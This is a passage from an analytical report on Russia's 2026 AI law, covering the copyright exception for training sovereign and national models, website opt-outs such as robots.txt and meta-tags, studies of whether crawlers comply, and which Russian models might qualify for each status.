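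Developers argued in August that payments to authors would raise their costs, according to BFM.ru's *ИИ-разработчики не хотят платить правообладателям за контент, на котором обучают ИИ-модели* (2026). That was a separate claim about a different proposal, so the 20–40 percent figure does not support it.

### The developers' case for free access

The developers' first argument is that there is too little text to train on. Under the March draft, sovereign and national models had to be trained on datasets put together in Russia by Russian citizens and companies. Rosneft told the ministry that this was technically unworkable, partly because open sources lacked enough relevant Russian-language data. The Chamber of Commerce and other groups added that every Russian model in operation relied on foreign components and open datasets. If there is too little domestic data for the domestic models the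 state wants, allowing publishers to withhold their archives makes the shortage worse.

A publisher could argue that the same shortage is a reason to be paid, since developers already pay for processors, electricity and engineers, which are also scarce. Free access might also reduce the supply of new text if newspapers lose readers to chatbots and employ fewer reporters. The developers' position is stronger for old articles than for future ones, because the law cannot affect whether old articles get written.

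A licensing duty in Russia would raise costs for Sber or Yandex but might not affect foreign rivals, because copyright law is territorial. A company that copies Russian articles on servers abroad is generally subject to the law of the country where it copies them. The March draft was meant to apply broadly, and the law firm MV Legal, in *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*, advised that it might affect any foreign AI solution used in Russia. But it is easier to make a foreign developer label its chatbot's output than to find out what the developer copied abroad several years earlier and collect a fee for it. The effect on competition depends on the size of the fee, which neither side had specified in May.

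Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits more than licence fees. Because courts start by counting each work separately, a newspaper with a million articles could in theory claim billions of roubles. This lets a publisher demand a fee based on the threat of a lawsuit rather than the usefulness of its articles. A copyright exception would remove that threat, as would a licence at a set price or a lower cap on compensation for training.

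The Big Data Association made a gentler argument in July. According to Antipov, it said that rights holders would keep control over content that could be used to fill models, and that the wording on training did not prevent anyone from accumulating high-quality paid datasets. This is true of clean, well-labelled files and of articles that a crawler cannot reach.

Once training is free, a developer will pay a newspaper no more than it would spend collecting and cleaning the same text itself. If that costs 300,000 roubles for an archive, a publisher that asks for 3 million will lose the sale, however useful its reporting is to the model. A market in paid datasets could survive under the March draft, but developers would be paying mainly for file preparation.

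### Could licences work for small outlets?

The publishers named in May had recognisable brands, large archives and lawyers. A newspaper in a town of 50,000 people might have two reporters and a part-time accountant, and it is unclear whether such a paper could sell a licence if the law required them.

Experience elsewhere suggests that licensing may do little for small newspapers. In The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, describes the market for training licences as largely limited to high-profile news sources such as the New York Times and companies such as Getty Images that can gather large amounts of content.

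Some invented figures show why. Suppose a developer sets aside 1 billion roubles a year for text and splits it among sources in proportion to the tokens each contributes to a 2-trillion-token dataset. That comes to 0.0005 roubles per token, or half a rouble for a 1,000-token article. A regional site with 20,000 such articles would get 10,000 roubles a year, and a national daily with a million would get 500,000. The regional site could easily spend its share on a lawyer before signing, since someone has to check which articles and photographs belong to freelancers or news agencies.

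If the developer instead pays only for licensed news, and the same billion roubles covers 10 billion tokens, each article earns 100 roubles, the regional site gets 2 million and the national daily gets 100 million. The choice of what to count can therefore matter far more to a small outlet than the rate it negotiates. In both cases, the national daily gets fifty times as much as the regional site.

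Pricing text by token count may also undervalue local reporting. Dozens of sites may carry the same agency story about a bank merger, but a developer needs only one copy. A report on why a town's only bridge has closed may exist in just one place, and it helps a model answer questions that no national paper covers. The small outlet also clearly owns that report, which is often not true of the agency copy it publishes. A fair price would reflect these differences, but a developer that buys text by the terabyte has little incentive to look for such reports and may not notice when they are missing.

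Small outlets could sell licences together through an intermediary. A press database or an association would collect articles from hundreds of papers, offer developers one contract and divide the money. Each developer would negotiate once instead of hundreds of times, and the papers would pay the intermediary for the service. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the deal structures, price precedents and intermediaries' shares that companies are settling now will be hard to change once they become normal. If the large publishers negotiate first and on their own, small papers may later have to accept terms that others wrote.

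A collecting society would go further. Russia already has such societies for music, which charge broadcasters and venues and pay composers, including some who never signed a contract with them. A society for the media would cover even a newspaper with two reporters that took no steps to join. Its distribution rules, rather than the market, would settle the hard question of how much each article is worth. And since an outlet that has not joined cannot easily refuse, the arrangement begins to look more like a copyright exception with payment than the licences publishers asked for in May.

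The Code also lets a rights holder publish a standard licence that others accept by using the work, and the licence may require payment. A small newspaper could use its website to set a price for training on its articles, without negotiating with anyone. Collecting the money would be difficult, because the newspaper would have to find out that a developer had used its articles. An outlet with no technical staff might benefit more from a rule requiring developers to publish the sources of their datasets than from the right to issue licences.

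BGP Litigation expected the March draft's localisation rules to concentrate the Russian market around a few large companies. That would make licensing easier to organise, since a publisher might need only four or five contracts to cover most of the market. It would also weaken publishers' bargaining position. If Sber and Yandex both declined, a regional newspaper would have few other buyers, and neither company needs any one regional newspaper's content.

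Russia has little experience with such licensing. The closest known example, Dzen's monthly payments for AI digests, shows that a large Russian platform can pay many outlets under one scheme when it wants a steady supply of fresh news. Digests are easier to price than training because the platform can see whose article it has summarised and how many people read the summary. A developer cannot measure one article's contribution to a trained model in the same way, so a training licence would need another basis for its price, such as archive size or a flat annual fee.

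## The June 2026 bill and the right to block training by technical means

The bill the government sent to the State Duma on 25 June kept the training exception and did not give publishers the licences they had asked for in May. It added an opt-out, which rights holders would exercise by technical means, mostly on their own websites.

### What stayed in the bill and what went

Kommersant, which had seen the version of the bill due before a government commission on 22 June, reported in *Правительство подготовило к внесению законопроект об ИИ* (2026) that it was down to 13 pages and 13 articles. An English summary of that version, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, listed copyright and training on protected data among the subjects moved to "future subordinate acts", meaning decrees the government would issue later. However, the bill introduced on 25 June included a copyright exception for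 AI training, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026).

The bill contained the exception. Both sides described it in early July, when the book, music and animation associations complained about it and Grigorenko's office defended the opt-out attached to it. A later decree could hardly have created the exception, since only the Civil Code may limit exclusive rights and a decree ranks below even an ordinary law.

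The drafters may have put the clause back after 22 June. More likely, the summary used "copyright" too broadly, because the drafters did remove other copyright rules. Denuo notes that they removed the provisions on copyright in works created by AI and on liability for the use of AI. Antipov reports both that copyright had been moved to subordinate acts and that the drafters had reworked the copyright provisions to let rights holders forbid training. These statements are compatible if the first mainly concerns who owns a model's output.

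| Subject | March draft | Shortened bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training on protected works without permission | Allowed, no opt-out | Allowed, with an opt-out by technical means |
| Payment for training | None | None |
| Copyright in works created by AI | Covered | Dropped |
| Liability for AI output | Covered | Dropped |
| Developer's guarantee that it infringes nobody's intellectual property | Included | Absent from Denuo's list of developers' duties |

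Denuo links the cuts to criticism from the Codification Council, which had found that parts of the March draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters addressed the criticism about AI-made works but left the training exception outside the Code, which the Council objected to in July.

### How a website refuses a crawler

Grigorenko's office explained the opt-out in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В России закрепят право на защиту авторского контента от ИИ* (2026), published on 7 July. A rights holder could restrict training on its content using "technical means", such as meta-tags on web pages. If a developer ignored the ban, the rights holder could bring a claim.

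A website has several ways to do this. The oldest is robots.txt, a plain text file that the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994 and that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, formalised in 2022. Suppose the newspaper with the merger article wants to keep out a crawler called ExampleBot. It puts these lines in the file:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
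```

The slash stands for the whole site. A well-behaved crawler then goes through these steps:

1. It downloads robots.txt before any other page.
2. It looks for rules under its own name, or, if there are none, for rules addressed to all crawlers.
3. It compares the address of the merger article with those rules.
4. It skips the article if the rules disallow that address.

The newspaper's server does not enforce the rules in robots.txt. If a crawler never opens the file, the server sends it the article as it would to a reader. The 2022 standard states that the rules are not a form of access control.

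The newspaper also has to know which crawlers to list by name. OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot, and Common Crawl, a non-profit that offers a huge free archive of web pages, uses CCBot. Banning all crawlers avoids the need to identify each one, but it also shuts out search engines, which few newspapers can do without. The choice is especially difficult with Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine and also develops AI models. Unless such a company uses a separate crawler name for collecting training data, a newspaper can't refuse training without risking its place in search results.

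A meta-tag is a line in a page's code that readers do not see. Website owners have long used such tags to keep individual pages out of search results, and in 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced one with the value "noai". A crawler has to download the page to find the tag, so the developer already has a copy of the merger article when it learns of the refusal, and must delete it to comply. Developers also strip out page code when they clean a dataset, so if the first company to collect the article overlooks the tag, the next company to use the dataset will probably never see it.

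The office gave meta-tags as an example but did not specify their wording. A small newspaper might write "noai" in good faith while a developer's software looks for a different word. A government order listing the recognised signals would easily fix this.

Paywalls, by contrast, can withhold the text itself. With a strict paywall, the server sends the article only to subscribers, so a crawler without a subscription gets only the headline and perhaps the first paragraph. Many newspapers use a softer version in which the server sends the whole article and a script in the reader's browser hides it, so a crawler that does not run the script gets the full text.

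| Method | What happens if the crawler ignores the refusal | Main drawback for the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | It gets the article | Must name each crawler or risk losing search traffic |
| Meta-tag | It keeps the article | No agreed wording |
| Soft paywall | It often gets the article | Irritates readers more than crawlers |
| Strict paywall | It gets a headline or extract | Fewer readers and less advertising |
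| Server blocks known crawlers by name or network address | It gets an error message, unless it disguises itself | Needs an engineer or a paid service |

### Whether a meta-tag counts as a restriction

The wording the Duma adopted on 8 July requires a publicly available work to be "available for analysis" without restriction by technical means (РИА Новости, *Госдума разрешила обучать ИИ-модели на объектах авторского права*, 2026). In ordinary language, such a restriction describes a paywall well but a meta-tag rather poorly, since the tag leaves the page open to everyone. Denuo reads the condition as a ban on getting around paywalls, subscriptions and other protection measures, and does not mention tags.

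A developer could also cite Article 1299 of the Civil Code, which defines technical means of protecting copyright as technologies that control access to a work or that prevent or limit acts the rights holder has not permitted. A meta-tag does none of these things by itself. The newspaper's lawyers would answer that lawmakers chose a different phrase in the AI bill, and that the government had publicly said tags were covered. The government's statement should carry some weight with a judge, but it was made to a newspaper and does not bind a court. A publisher that relies only on tags therefore takes a risk that a strict paywall would avoid.

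The promised right to bring a claim adds little to existing law, under which the newspaper can already seek compensation for unlicensed copying. The word the office used for the claim, *претензия*, means the written demand that Russian companies usually have to send each other before suing for such compensation. The bill could have helped rights holders more, for example by setting a fixed penalty for ignoring a refusal or requiring developers to disclose what they had collected.

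### Copies the refusal does not reach

A ban in robots.txt affects only future visits. If a developer copied the merger article in 2024 and the newspaper adds a ban in 2026, the developer still has the file. Common Crawl has been collecting pages since 2008, and a developer that downloads one of its older archives never contacts the newspaper's server. The condition, as РИА Новости reports it, does not specify when an article must be freely available. The newspaper would say that the article was no longer freely available when training began, while the developer would say that it was still freely available when it was copied. Requiring developers to check for current refusals before each new training run would protect publishers better, but developers would have to check billions of stored pages against the websites they came from.

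Reposts cause more trouble for news than for most other writing. Suppose the newspaper blocks every AI crawler, but thirty other sites carry the merger article, some under contract and some without permission. Each site has its own robots.txt, and the newspaper controls only its own. If it posts the full text on a social network, the platform decides what crawlers may do there. The newspaper can ban training in its contracts with partners, but it has no contract with the sites that took the article without permission.

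It is unclear whether an unauthorised copy would make the article "available" in the legal sense, because the reported condition does not specify who must have made the work available. A court could interpret the condition as requiring the rights holder's consent, since otherwise a pirate could override the author's refusal just by uploading the text. That would be a sensible reading, but lawmakers could have made the requirement explicit.

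Some works have no web page. A novelist whose book exists only in print has nowhere to put a tag. A composer's songs may be on several streaming services, but the services control the technical settings. Publishers and record companies can sometimes demand protection by contract, but an individual author rarely can. Newspapers, by contrast, run the websites where their articles first appear. This difference probably explains why book and music organisations were so prominent in the July appeal.

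Under the adopted text, as under the March draft, a developer whose model qualifies for the exception needs only a lawfully obtained copy of a work to train on it. Read literally, this would let the developer buy a novel, scan it and train on it regardless of any tag or paywall. The opt-out would then protect works only from crawlers.

### How often AI crawlers comply

Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran a controlled test in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). Over 40 days, they tightened the robots.txt rules on university websites from mild requests, such as waiting between visits, to bans. They used server logs to track 130 self-identified crawlers and many anonymous ones. The crawlers complied less often as the rules became stricter, and those that collect pages for AI search rarely checked the file at all. The design is strong because the researchers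 changed the rules themselves and could compare each crawler's behaviour before and after. But the test covered only one university, whose pages may attract different crawlers than a newspaper's.

Enze Liu and colleagues reported more encouraging results for large companies in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025). Most of the big developers' crawlers they tested respected robots.txt, with the clear exception of Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants were less compliant. About 60 percent of the 203 professional artists they surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, and many artists' websites ran on hosting services that gave them little or no control over the file, so these artists often could not use it to opt out.

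Commercial data suggest that compliance with robots.txt was getting worse. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers for access, reported that the share of AI crawler requests ignoring robots.txt on its clients' sites rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. These figures call for some caution because TollBit sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Its count also includes pages that AI assistants fetch because a user has just asked about them, and some companies openly treat those visits as exempt from robots.txt.

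In August 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic and also sells crawler blocking, tested whether the AI search service Perplexity obeyed crawling bans. Its engineers registered new domains that no search engine had listed and banned all crawlers from them. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still gave details of their contents. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to a Perplexity crawler posing as an ordinary browser, in addition to the 20 to 25 million made under Perplexity's own name. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped crawling when it found the ban.

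Even if most crawlers obey the ban, an article may still circulate, because it takes only one copy. If 20 crawlers visit a site and each independently has a 5 percent chance of ignoring the ban, the chance that at least one copies the article is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. That crawler's owner may then share the dataset with others.

These studies deal mostly with foreign companies and contain little about how Sber or VK collects text. Russian developers have some reason to behave better at home, since a Moscow newspaper can sue them much more easily than it can sue ByteDance. But even if a company's own crawler obeys sites' restrictions, the ready-made archives it trains on may include articles whose owners refused to allow training.

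### Proving that a developer ignored the ban

A newspaper's server logs the time of each request, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. If the log shows that ExampleBot requested the merger article a week after the ban, the newspaper has good evidence that the developer copied the page. The newspaper should also keep dated copies of its robots.txt file or have a notary certify it, as Russian litigants often do with web pages. However, the log does not show what the developer did after copying the page, and it does not help if the crawler hid its name or the text came from an archive.

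It is harder to tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a given text. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several statistical methods for doing this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data were public, so they could check the results. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing, so such a test would give a newspaper little evidence in court.

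Another idea is to hide invented sentences in web pages and later check AI models for traces of them. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tried this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, just above the minimum size for a large foundation model under the AI law. They could not detect medium-length traps that appeared 100 times in the training data. They could detect longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, but only moderately well, as the test ranked a trap from the training data above an unused one about 75 percent of the time. A newspaper would have to hide the same passage on its site many times, and developers' software for removing duplicates might well delete it.

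Russian commercial courts expect each side to prove the facts it relies on. Once a newspaper has shown that a developer used its article, the developer should have to show that the exception applied, including that the article carried no technical restriction. That would make the question of the restriction much easier for the newspaper, but it would still have to prove that the developer used the article, and the bill did not require developers to publish or even keep a list of their sources.

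### The associations' appeal of 6 July

On the evening of 6 July, the day before the bill's first reading, Kommersant reported a new appeal from the media industry. The book union, the music federation and the animation association signed it, together with companies from their industries. According to Antipov, they wanted legal conditions for licensing and a part in preparing amendments for the second reading. Neither Antipov nor Sostav.ru, in *Правообладатели требуют доработать законопроект об ИИ* (2026), quotes a clause that the associations drafted.

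The Duma had approved the bill in first reading by the end of 7 July, as Известия reported in *Запутались в нейросетях* (2026), and it completed the second and third readings by the following afternoon. This left trade associations almost no time to circulate an amendment to their members, let alone negotiate it with the government.

The associations' main objection was that the bill contained a right to forbid training but no mechanism for licensing. This objection seems to be about bargaining power, since any publisher can already sign a licensing contract with any developer. If developers can find most of a publisher's archive on other sites, or train on a copy they bought, the publisher's refusal does little to stop them and they have little reason to pay for a licence.

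The associations also warned that Russia would become a free training ground for AI and that authors would have less reason to create new works. The first warning is exaggerated if rights holders can really refuse, though many could not in practice. The second depends on whether people use models instead of reading or listening to the works the models were trained on, and neither retelling gives any figures.

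The music federation complained more specifically that developers could train on songs, lyrics, voices and performing styles without permission, and that their models could then imitate these without any payment. It considered this contrary to the Civil Code. That argument is serious for recordings and lyrics, which the Code clearly protects, but weaker for performing style, because copyright does not stop a human singer from imitating another singer's manner either. An opt-out designed for web pages would not help singers much, because they can't attach a tag to a voice that is already on thousands of recordings.

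Rights holders told the authorities that free use would give technology giants a market advantage, according to Vedomosti's *Правообладатели предупредили власти о рисках из-за принятия законопроекта об ИИ* (2026). The opt-out does put more work on rights holders than on developers. A developer writes one crawler, while thousands of publishers, authors and studios each have to learn how to block it and keep checking that the block still works. Under a licensing rule, the developer would have to seek permission. IT experts were among those who wanted changes to the bill and payments to authors, along with artists, record labels and book publishers, according to BFM.ru's *Креативная индустрия России недовольна законопроектом о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

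### The government's answer

The government had prepared the bill under Grigorenko's direction, as Парламентская газета noted in *Совет Думы направил в рассылку законопроект о развитии технологий ИИ* (2026), so his office was defending its own work. It promised further work with the industry and replied that the bill set only framework principles. It told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the copyright provisions reflected discussions with business. The opt-out was a real concession compared with the March draft. But the office did not take up the request for licensing or explain how an author without a website could refuse.

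Anton Tkachev, first deputy chair of the Duma's information technology committee, gave a fuller defence three days after the vote. He told Вести, in *В Госдуме намерены доработать вопрос об авторских правах в законе об ИИ* (2026), that strict rules could be a trap because Russian developers would follow them while developers in the West or Asia might ignore them, and Russia would end up as a "donor of valuable information".

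Foreign non-compliance is a real problem, as the crawler studies suggest, but a free exception for Russian developers does nothing to stop foreign companies from copying Russian websites. It only gives domestic companies the same material on similar terms. Tkachev's argument is about competition between developers, and under it authors would be paid by neither foreign nor domestic companies. He also said that copyright was a matter for the Civil Code and that work on the question would continue, which came close to conceding the Codification Council's objection to the bill he had just helped to pass.

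## The law signed in July 2026 and which developers may train for free

The training exception that the Duma passed on 8 July became Article 10(2) of Federal Law No. 243-FZ. LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон...* (2026), a news item on a website for Russian Linux users, reproduces it in full. Neither the upper house nor the president can reword a law the Duma has passed, so Putin signed the same text on 26 July.

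### What Article 10 allows

Under Article 10(2), a developer does not infringe copyright or related rights by consulting the information in a work in order to apply the work's content in practice. This includes:

- extracting, comparing, classifying and analysing patterns, trends and correlations in the work by computer;
- reproducing the work through short-term recording in computer memory, exclusively to train a sovereign or national model.

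The developer must also meet one of these conditions:

- it uses a lawfully obtained copy of the work;
- the work has been made available to the public and is open to analysis without restriction by technical means, such as a paywall.

The phrase about applying a work's content in practice comes from Article 1270 of the Civil Code, under which a cook who follows a recipe does not "use" the cookbook. By borrowing it, the drafters came close to Nikiforov's argument that training is not a use of a work. But they also expressly permitted some copying, and that permission would be unnecessary if his argument were enough.

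Article 10 covers related rights, which the March draft left out. Record companies and newspapers with large databases can therefore no longer use an argument they might have made against that draft.

The words "exclusively to train a sovereign or national model" follow the permission to copy, so a developer of any other model could argue that they restrict only copying, not analysis. This argument would not help the developer much, because a computer must copy a text before it can find patterns in it. Law firms, including sl.legal in *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), generally read the whole exception as applying only to developers of sovereign and national models.

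Article 10 does not mention payment, and Denuo assumes that the use is free. That is the natural reading, because the Civil Code expressly provides for a fee where it lets people use a work without permission but not for free. BFM.ru's *Разработчиков моделей ИИ могут обязать выплачивать компенсацию правообладателям* (2026) describes the August plan to compensate rights holders, and developers could still lose this advantage if lawmakers adopt it.

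The word "and" in the last condition was a late change. In the first-reading text of 7 July, a work qualified if it was either available to the public or open to analysis without technical restrictions, according to РАПСИ's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026). An article on an open page would therefore have qualified whatever tags the newspaper had added. Grigorenko's office told Rossiyskaya Gazeta the same day that rights holders could refuse training by technical means, but the bill did not give them that right until the second reading, a day later. Denuo's summary has "and/or" here, which is closer to the earlier version.

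### When the limit to sovereign and national models appeared

KKMP's summary of the March draft doesn't mention any limit to particular models. By early May, the drafters were planning privileges for domestic models. A version seen by Kommersant gave sovereign and national models access to state data for training, subject to approval by the FSB and FSTEC, www1.ru (2026) reported. This privilege did not cover newspaper articles.

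The version of 22 June applied only to large foundation models and reserved state support for the two statuses. РАПСИ's list of the main changes that deputies made between the first and second readings includes the new "and" and the removal of individuals from the definition of a developer, but not the limit to sovereign and national models. If deputies had added such an important limit overnight, РАПСИ would probably have listed it, so the limit was most likely in the bill from 25 June. But the list may be incomplete, and the limit could have entered the text at any time between the March draft and the vote on 8 July.

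The change hurt ordinary businesses more than it hurt the largest developers. A bank that trains a small model for its customer chatbot could have relied on the March clause but cannot rely on Article 10. Sber loses little because it can apply for either status.

### What short-term recording leaves out

Article 10 does not define "short-term". Article 1270 of the Civil Code uses the same term for temporary copies, and a newspaper would argue that the term means the same thing in both places. On that reading, the exception does not cover files on the developer's disks.

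A developer would reply that this makes the exception almost useless, because training a large model takes weeks or months and the text has to be stored during that time. Lawmakers who permitted copying for training presumably meant to permit enough of it to train a model. The developer would therefore read "short-term" as lasting until training ends.

| Copy | If "short-term" means moments | If it lasts until training ends |
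|---|---|---|
| Downloaded article saved to disk | Not covered | Covered if the developer then deletes it |
| Cleaned dataset | Not covered | Covered if the developer then deletes it |
| File of tokens | Not covered | Covered if the developer then deletes it |
| Batch in processor memory | Covered | Covered |
| Dataset kept for the next model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Long-term backup | Not covered | Not covered |

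The developer's reading is reasonable, but it does not cover a dataset that the company keeps. If Sber downloaded the merger article in April 2027, finished training in July and kept the file for a model planned for 2028, it would be hard to call that recording short-term. Developers would need licences for stored copies or have to rely on the Code's general rules, which probably do not help them.

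A company that compiles datasets for sale without training models itself seems to fall outside the exception. The March draft named building a dataset as a permitted purpose, but Article 10 mentions only training. Vorozhevich had argued for an exception in the Civil Code that expressly included data collection, and lawmakers did not adopt that wording either.

Developers may be able to get around the problem by using a lawfully obtained copy. If a publisher sells a developer an archive on terms that let it keep the files, the developer can store them for years and make new short-term copies for each model. This gives publishers something to sell, though the developer would be paying for the right to store the text, not to train on it.

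Sovereign status makes the storage problem worse. The developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce its whole development, including training. Repeating a training run exactly requires the same text in the same order, so the obvious way to pass this test is to keep the dataset, but the exception does not cover keeping it. A developer could save a list of web addresses and download everything again, but newspapers edit and delete articles. The government might avoid the conflict by accepting proof that the company can train a comparable model. National models do not have to meet the reproducibility test, so the conflict affects only the more demanding sovereign status.

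Article 10 also does not cover AI services that fetch news for their users. According to LINUX.ORG.RU's *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ для энтузиастов...* (2026), an article-by-article reading of the signed law, training means selecting a model's parameters. Summarising a fetched news story does not involve selecting parameters, so the owner of an AI assistant needs another legal basis for copying the story.

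### The tests for sovereign and national status

Both statuses are only for large foundation models, so a model with 900 million parameters gets no exception even if it is entirely Russian. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the tests, most of which apply to both statuses.

| Test | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian-controlled company | Russian-controlled company |
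| Data centres | In Russia and owned by Russian companies | The same |
| Official check | Compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Control of the model | Developer determines and changes its characteristics at every stage | Developer determines and changes its essential characteristics |
| Reproducibility | Developer can repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
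| Components from elsewhere | Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that only domestic ones qualify | Allowed under an open licence, including other large foundation models |

A developer passes the ownership test if the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other nationality controls more than 50 percent of its votes, directly or indirectly. For example, a developer passes if such a citizen holds 60 percent of the votes in a holding company that holds 60 percent of the votes in the developer, even though the citizen's economic share is only 36 percent. A company would fail if a founder with 51 percent of the votes acquired a second nationality, or if the founder split the votes evenly with a foreign partner.

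The values check is the hardest test to predict because the government still has to write the procedure. Officials might ask a model a few hundred questions and grade the answers, or they might inspect its training data. Publishers would be interested in the second approach because a ministry would then hold a file of sources that someone could ask a court to obtain.

The government must also list the "essential characteristics" of a national model. The law's examples are the structure, the software and the configurable parameters. This list will determine how much of a foreign model a Russian company has to change before it can call the result national.

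### A Russian firm training from scratch, a firm using Qwen and a foreign company

A Russian firm that trains its own model from random starting parameters has the best claim to sovereign status. It would need a Russian-owned data centre and would have to document the process well enough to repeat it. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) says sovereign models may contain only domestic components. If that includes the standard software libraries for training, most of which come from abroad, hardly any model could qualify. Pepeliaev Group's list of tests contains no ban on foreign components. If officials interpreted the rule that strictly, the firm could apply instead for national status, which carries the same right to train on newspaper articles.

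The second firm starts from Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It cannot make a sovereign model this way because, in Denuo's reading, the reproducible process includes the initial coefficients, meaning the parameters a model has before training starts. Here those parameters came from Alibaba's own training, which the Russian firm cannot repeat.

The firm can still seek national status if the version of Qwen it uses has an open licence. The law expressly lets national models use other large foundation models. A strict official might object that Alibaba determined the model's structure, but the permission would mean very little if the developer had to redesign everything it borrowed. The firm probably needs to show that it controls its own version and can change it without asking Alibaba.

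Article 10 would cover only the firm's additional training. Alibaba may already have trained Qwen on articles from the same Moscow newspaper, in which case the Russian firm benefits without copying them again. The newspaper would have to pursue Alibaba under the law of the country where Alibaba made the copies.

A foreign company fails the ownership test even if it rents a Russian data centre and officials approve of its model's answers. It may still be a minority partner in a Russian developer, since the 50 percent rule leaves room for joint ventures, according to Denuo. A proposed amendment could narrow this route by classifying AI development as a strategic activity. Foreign investors would then need official approval for some deals, according to *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Firm.One.

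| | Russian firm, from scratch | Russian firm, on Qwen | Foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent Russian control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russian data centres | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Legal and values check | Possible | Possible | Irrelevant without Russian control |
| Reproducible training | Possible | No | Irrelevant without Russian control |
| Best available status | Sovereign | National | None |
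| Free training under Article 10 | Yes, with status | Yes, with status | No |

The law limits the term "developer" to companies and sole traders, which excludes a hobbyist who adapts an open model at home. Only companies can obtain a status under the law. Everyone else may build models but has to use openly licensed texts, obtain licences or take the risk of relying on the Civil Code's general rules.

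### Which existing models might qualify

Most of the best-known Russian models appear to be candidates only for national status. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded from tests that four of the five models below were based on Qwen.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Best status it might get |
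|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sber | Its own, with a design inspired by DeepSeek V3 | Sovereign |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | National |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | National |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen-2.5-32B | National |
| BerryLM | Wildberries | A version of Qwen | National |

The evidence is strongest for Yandex, whose documentation describes starting from Qwen's parameters instead of random ones. Yandex wrote that this cut a full training cycle to about a tenth of its length. A company under pressure to release a competitive assistant therefore has an obvious reason to accept the lesser status.

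Sber's developers acknowledge that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 inspired GigaChat. This should not rule out sovereign status, because following a published design is different from starting with someone else's parameters. Sber passes the ownership test because the state controls it. The other companies would have to prove who controls their votes, and every applicant must still pass the values check. The last column is therefore only a guess about what each model's technical origins allow.

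### Whether developers can rely on the exception before March 2027

The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but Article 10 and the rules on model status and developers' duties start on 1 March 2027. No developer can rely on the exception before then. Starting Article 10 in September would have made no difference, because no model could yet hold either status.

The exception also does not cover earlier copying, since Russian civil legislation does not normally apply to events before it takes effect. If a developer copies the merger article in December 2026, the general rules of the Civil Code determine whether that copy is lawful. Deleting the copy in February would not undo an infringement, and a newspaper normally has three years to sue once it knows of the infringement and who committed it. A cautious developer would wait until March to collect articles, though few are likely to stop work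 for that long.

It may still be unclear in March who can train for free. Officials can check a model's values only after it has been trained, but Article 10 protects the training of a sovereign or national model. A company starting work on 2 March would therefore have no status for its model. It could argue that the exception depends on its purpose, and a court might well agree, since otherwise no new model could ever qualify. But if the finished model failed the check, publishers could claim that the exception had never covered the company's copying of their articles. The law does not provide for this case. The government could reduce the risk by granting provisional status before training, perhaps with a deadline for the final check.

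For existing models, the exception would not cover training done before they obtained sovereign status. If Sber obtained that status for GigaChat in April 2027, the exception could cover later rounds of training but not GigaChat's earlier training on articles.

Article 10 may change before anyone uses it. On the day of the vote, the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said that deputies would have to return to the law's main provisions by the end of the year, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). In late September Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Duma committee that deals with the Civil Code, told a legal forum in Kazan that Article 10 needed more work, as Татар-информ's *Крашенинников в Казани* (2026) reported. He complained that anyone who lawfully acquired a work could let AI "eat" it, and that the rights of authors,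 broadcasters and newspapers no longer counted. His complaint overstates what the article permits, since the article doesn't cover stored datasets or most developers. But public criticism from someone in his position, five months before the rule takes effect, gives developers little reason to build a business plan around it.

### The case for favouring domestic developers

The explanatory note lists technological independence and security among the bill's aims. A Russian ministry or hospital that depends on a foreign model could lose access to it because of sanctions or a decision in another country. This risk is lower for a model that a Russian company runs in a Russian data centre, and Russian courts can more easily enforce their judgments against its developer. On this argument, free training is a subsidy for infrastructure that the state wants to have in Russia.

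Free training also subsidizes developers at little expense to the state, because publishers and authors bear the cost. bne IntelliNews puts the combined Russian budget for AI hardware at 1.5 to 2.5 billion dollars. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected to spend 635 to 665 billion dollars on capital investments in 2026, roughly 250 to 440 times as much. The comparison is loose, since capital investment includes much besides AI hardware, but Russia is so far behind that it has reason to make every input as cheap as it can.

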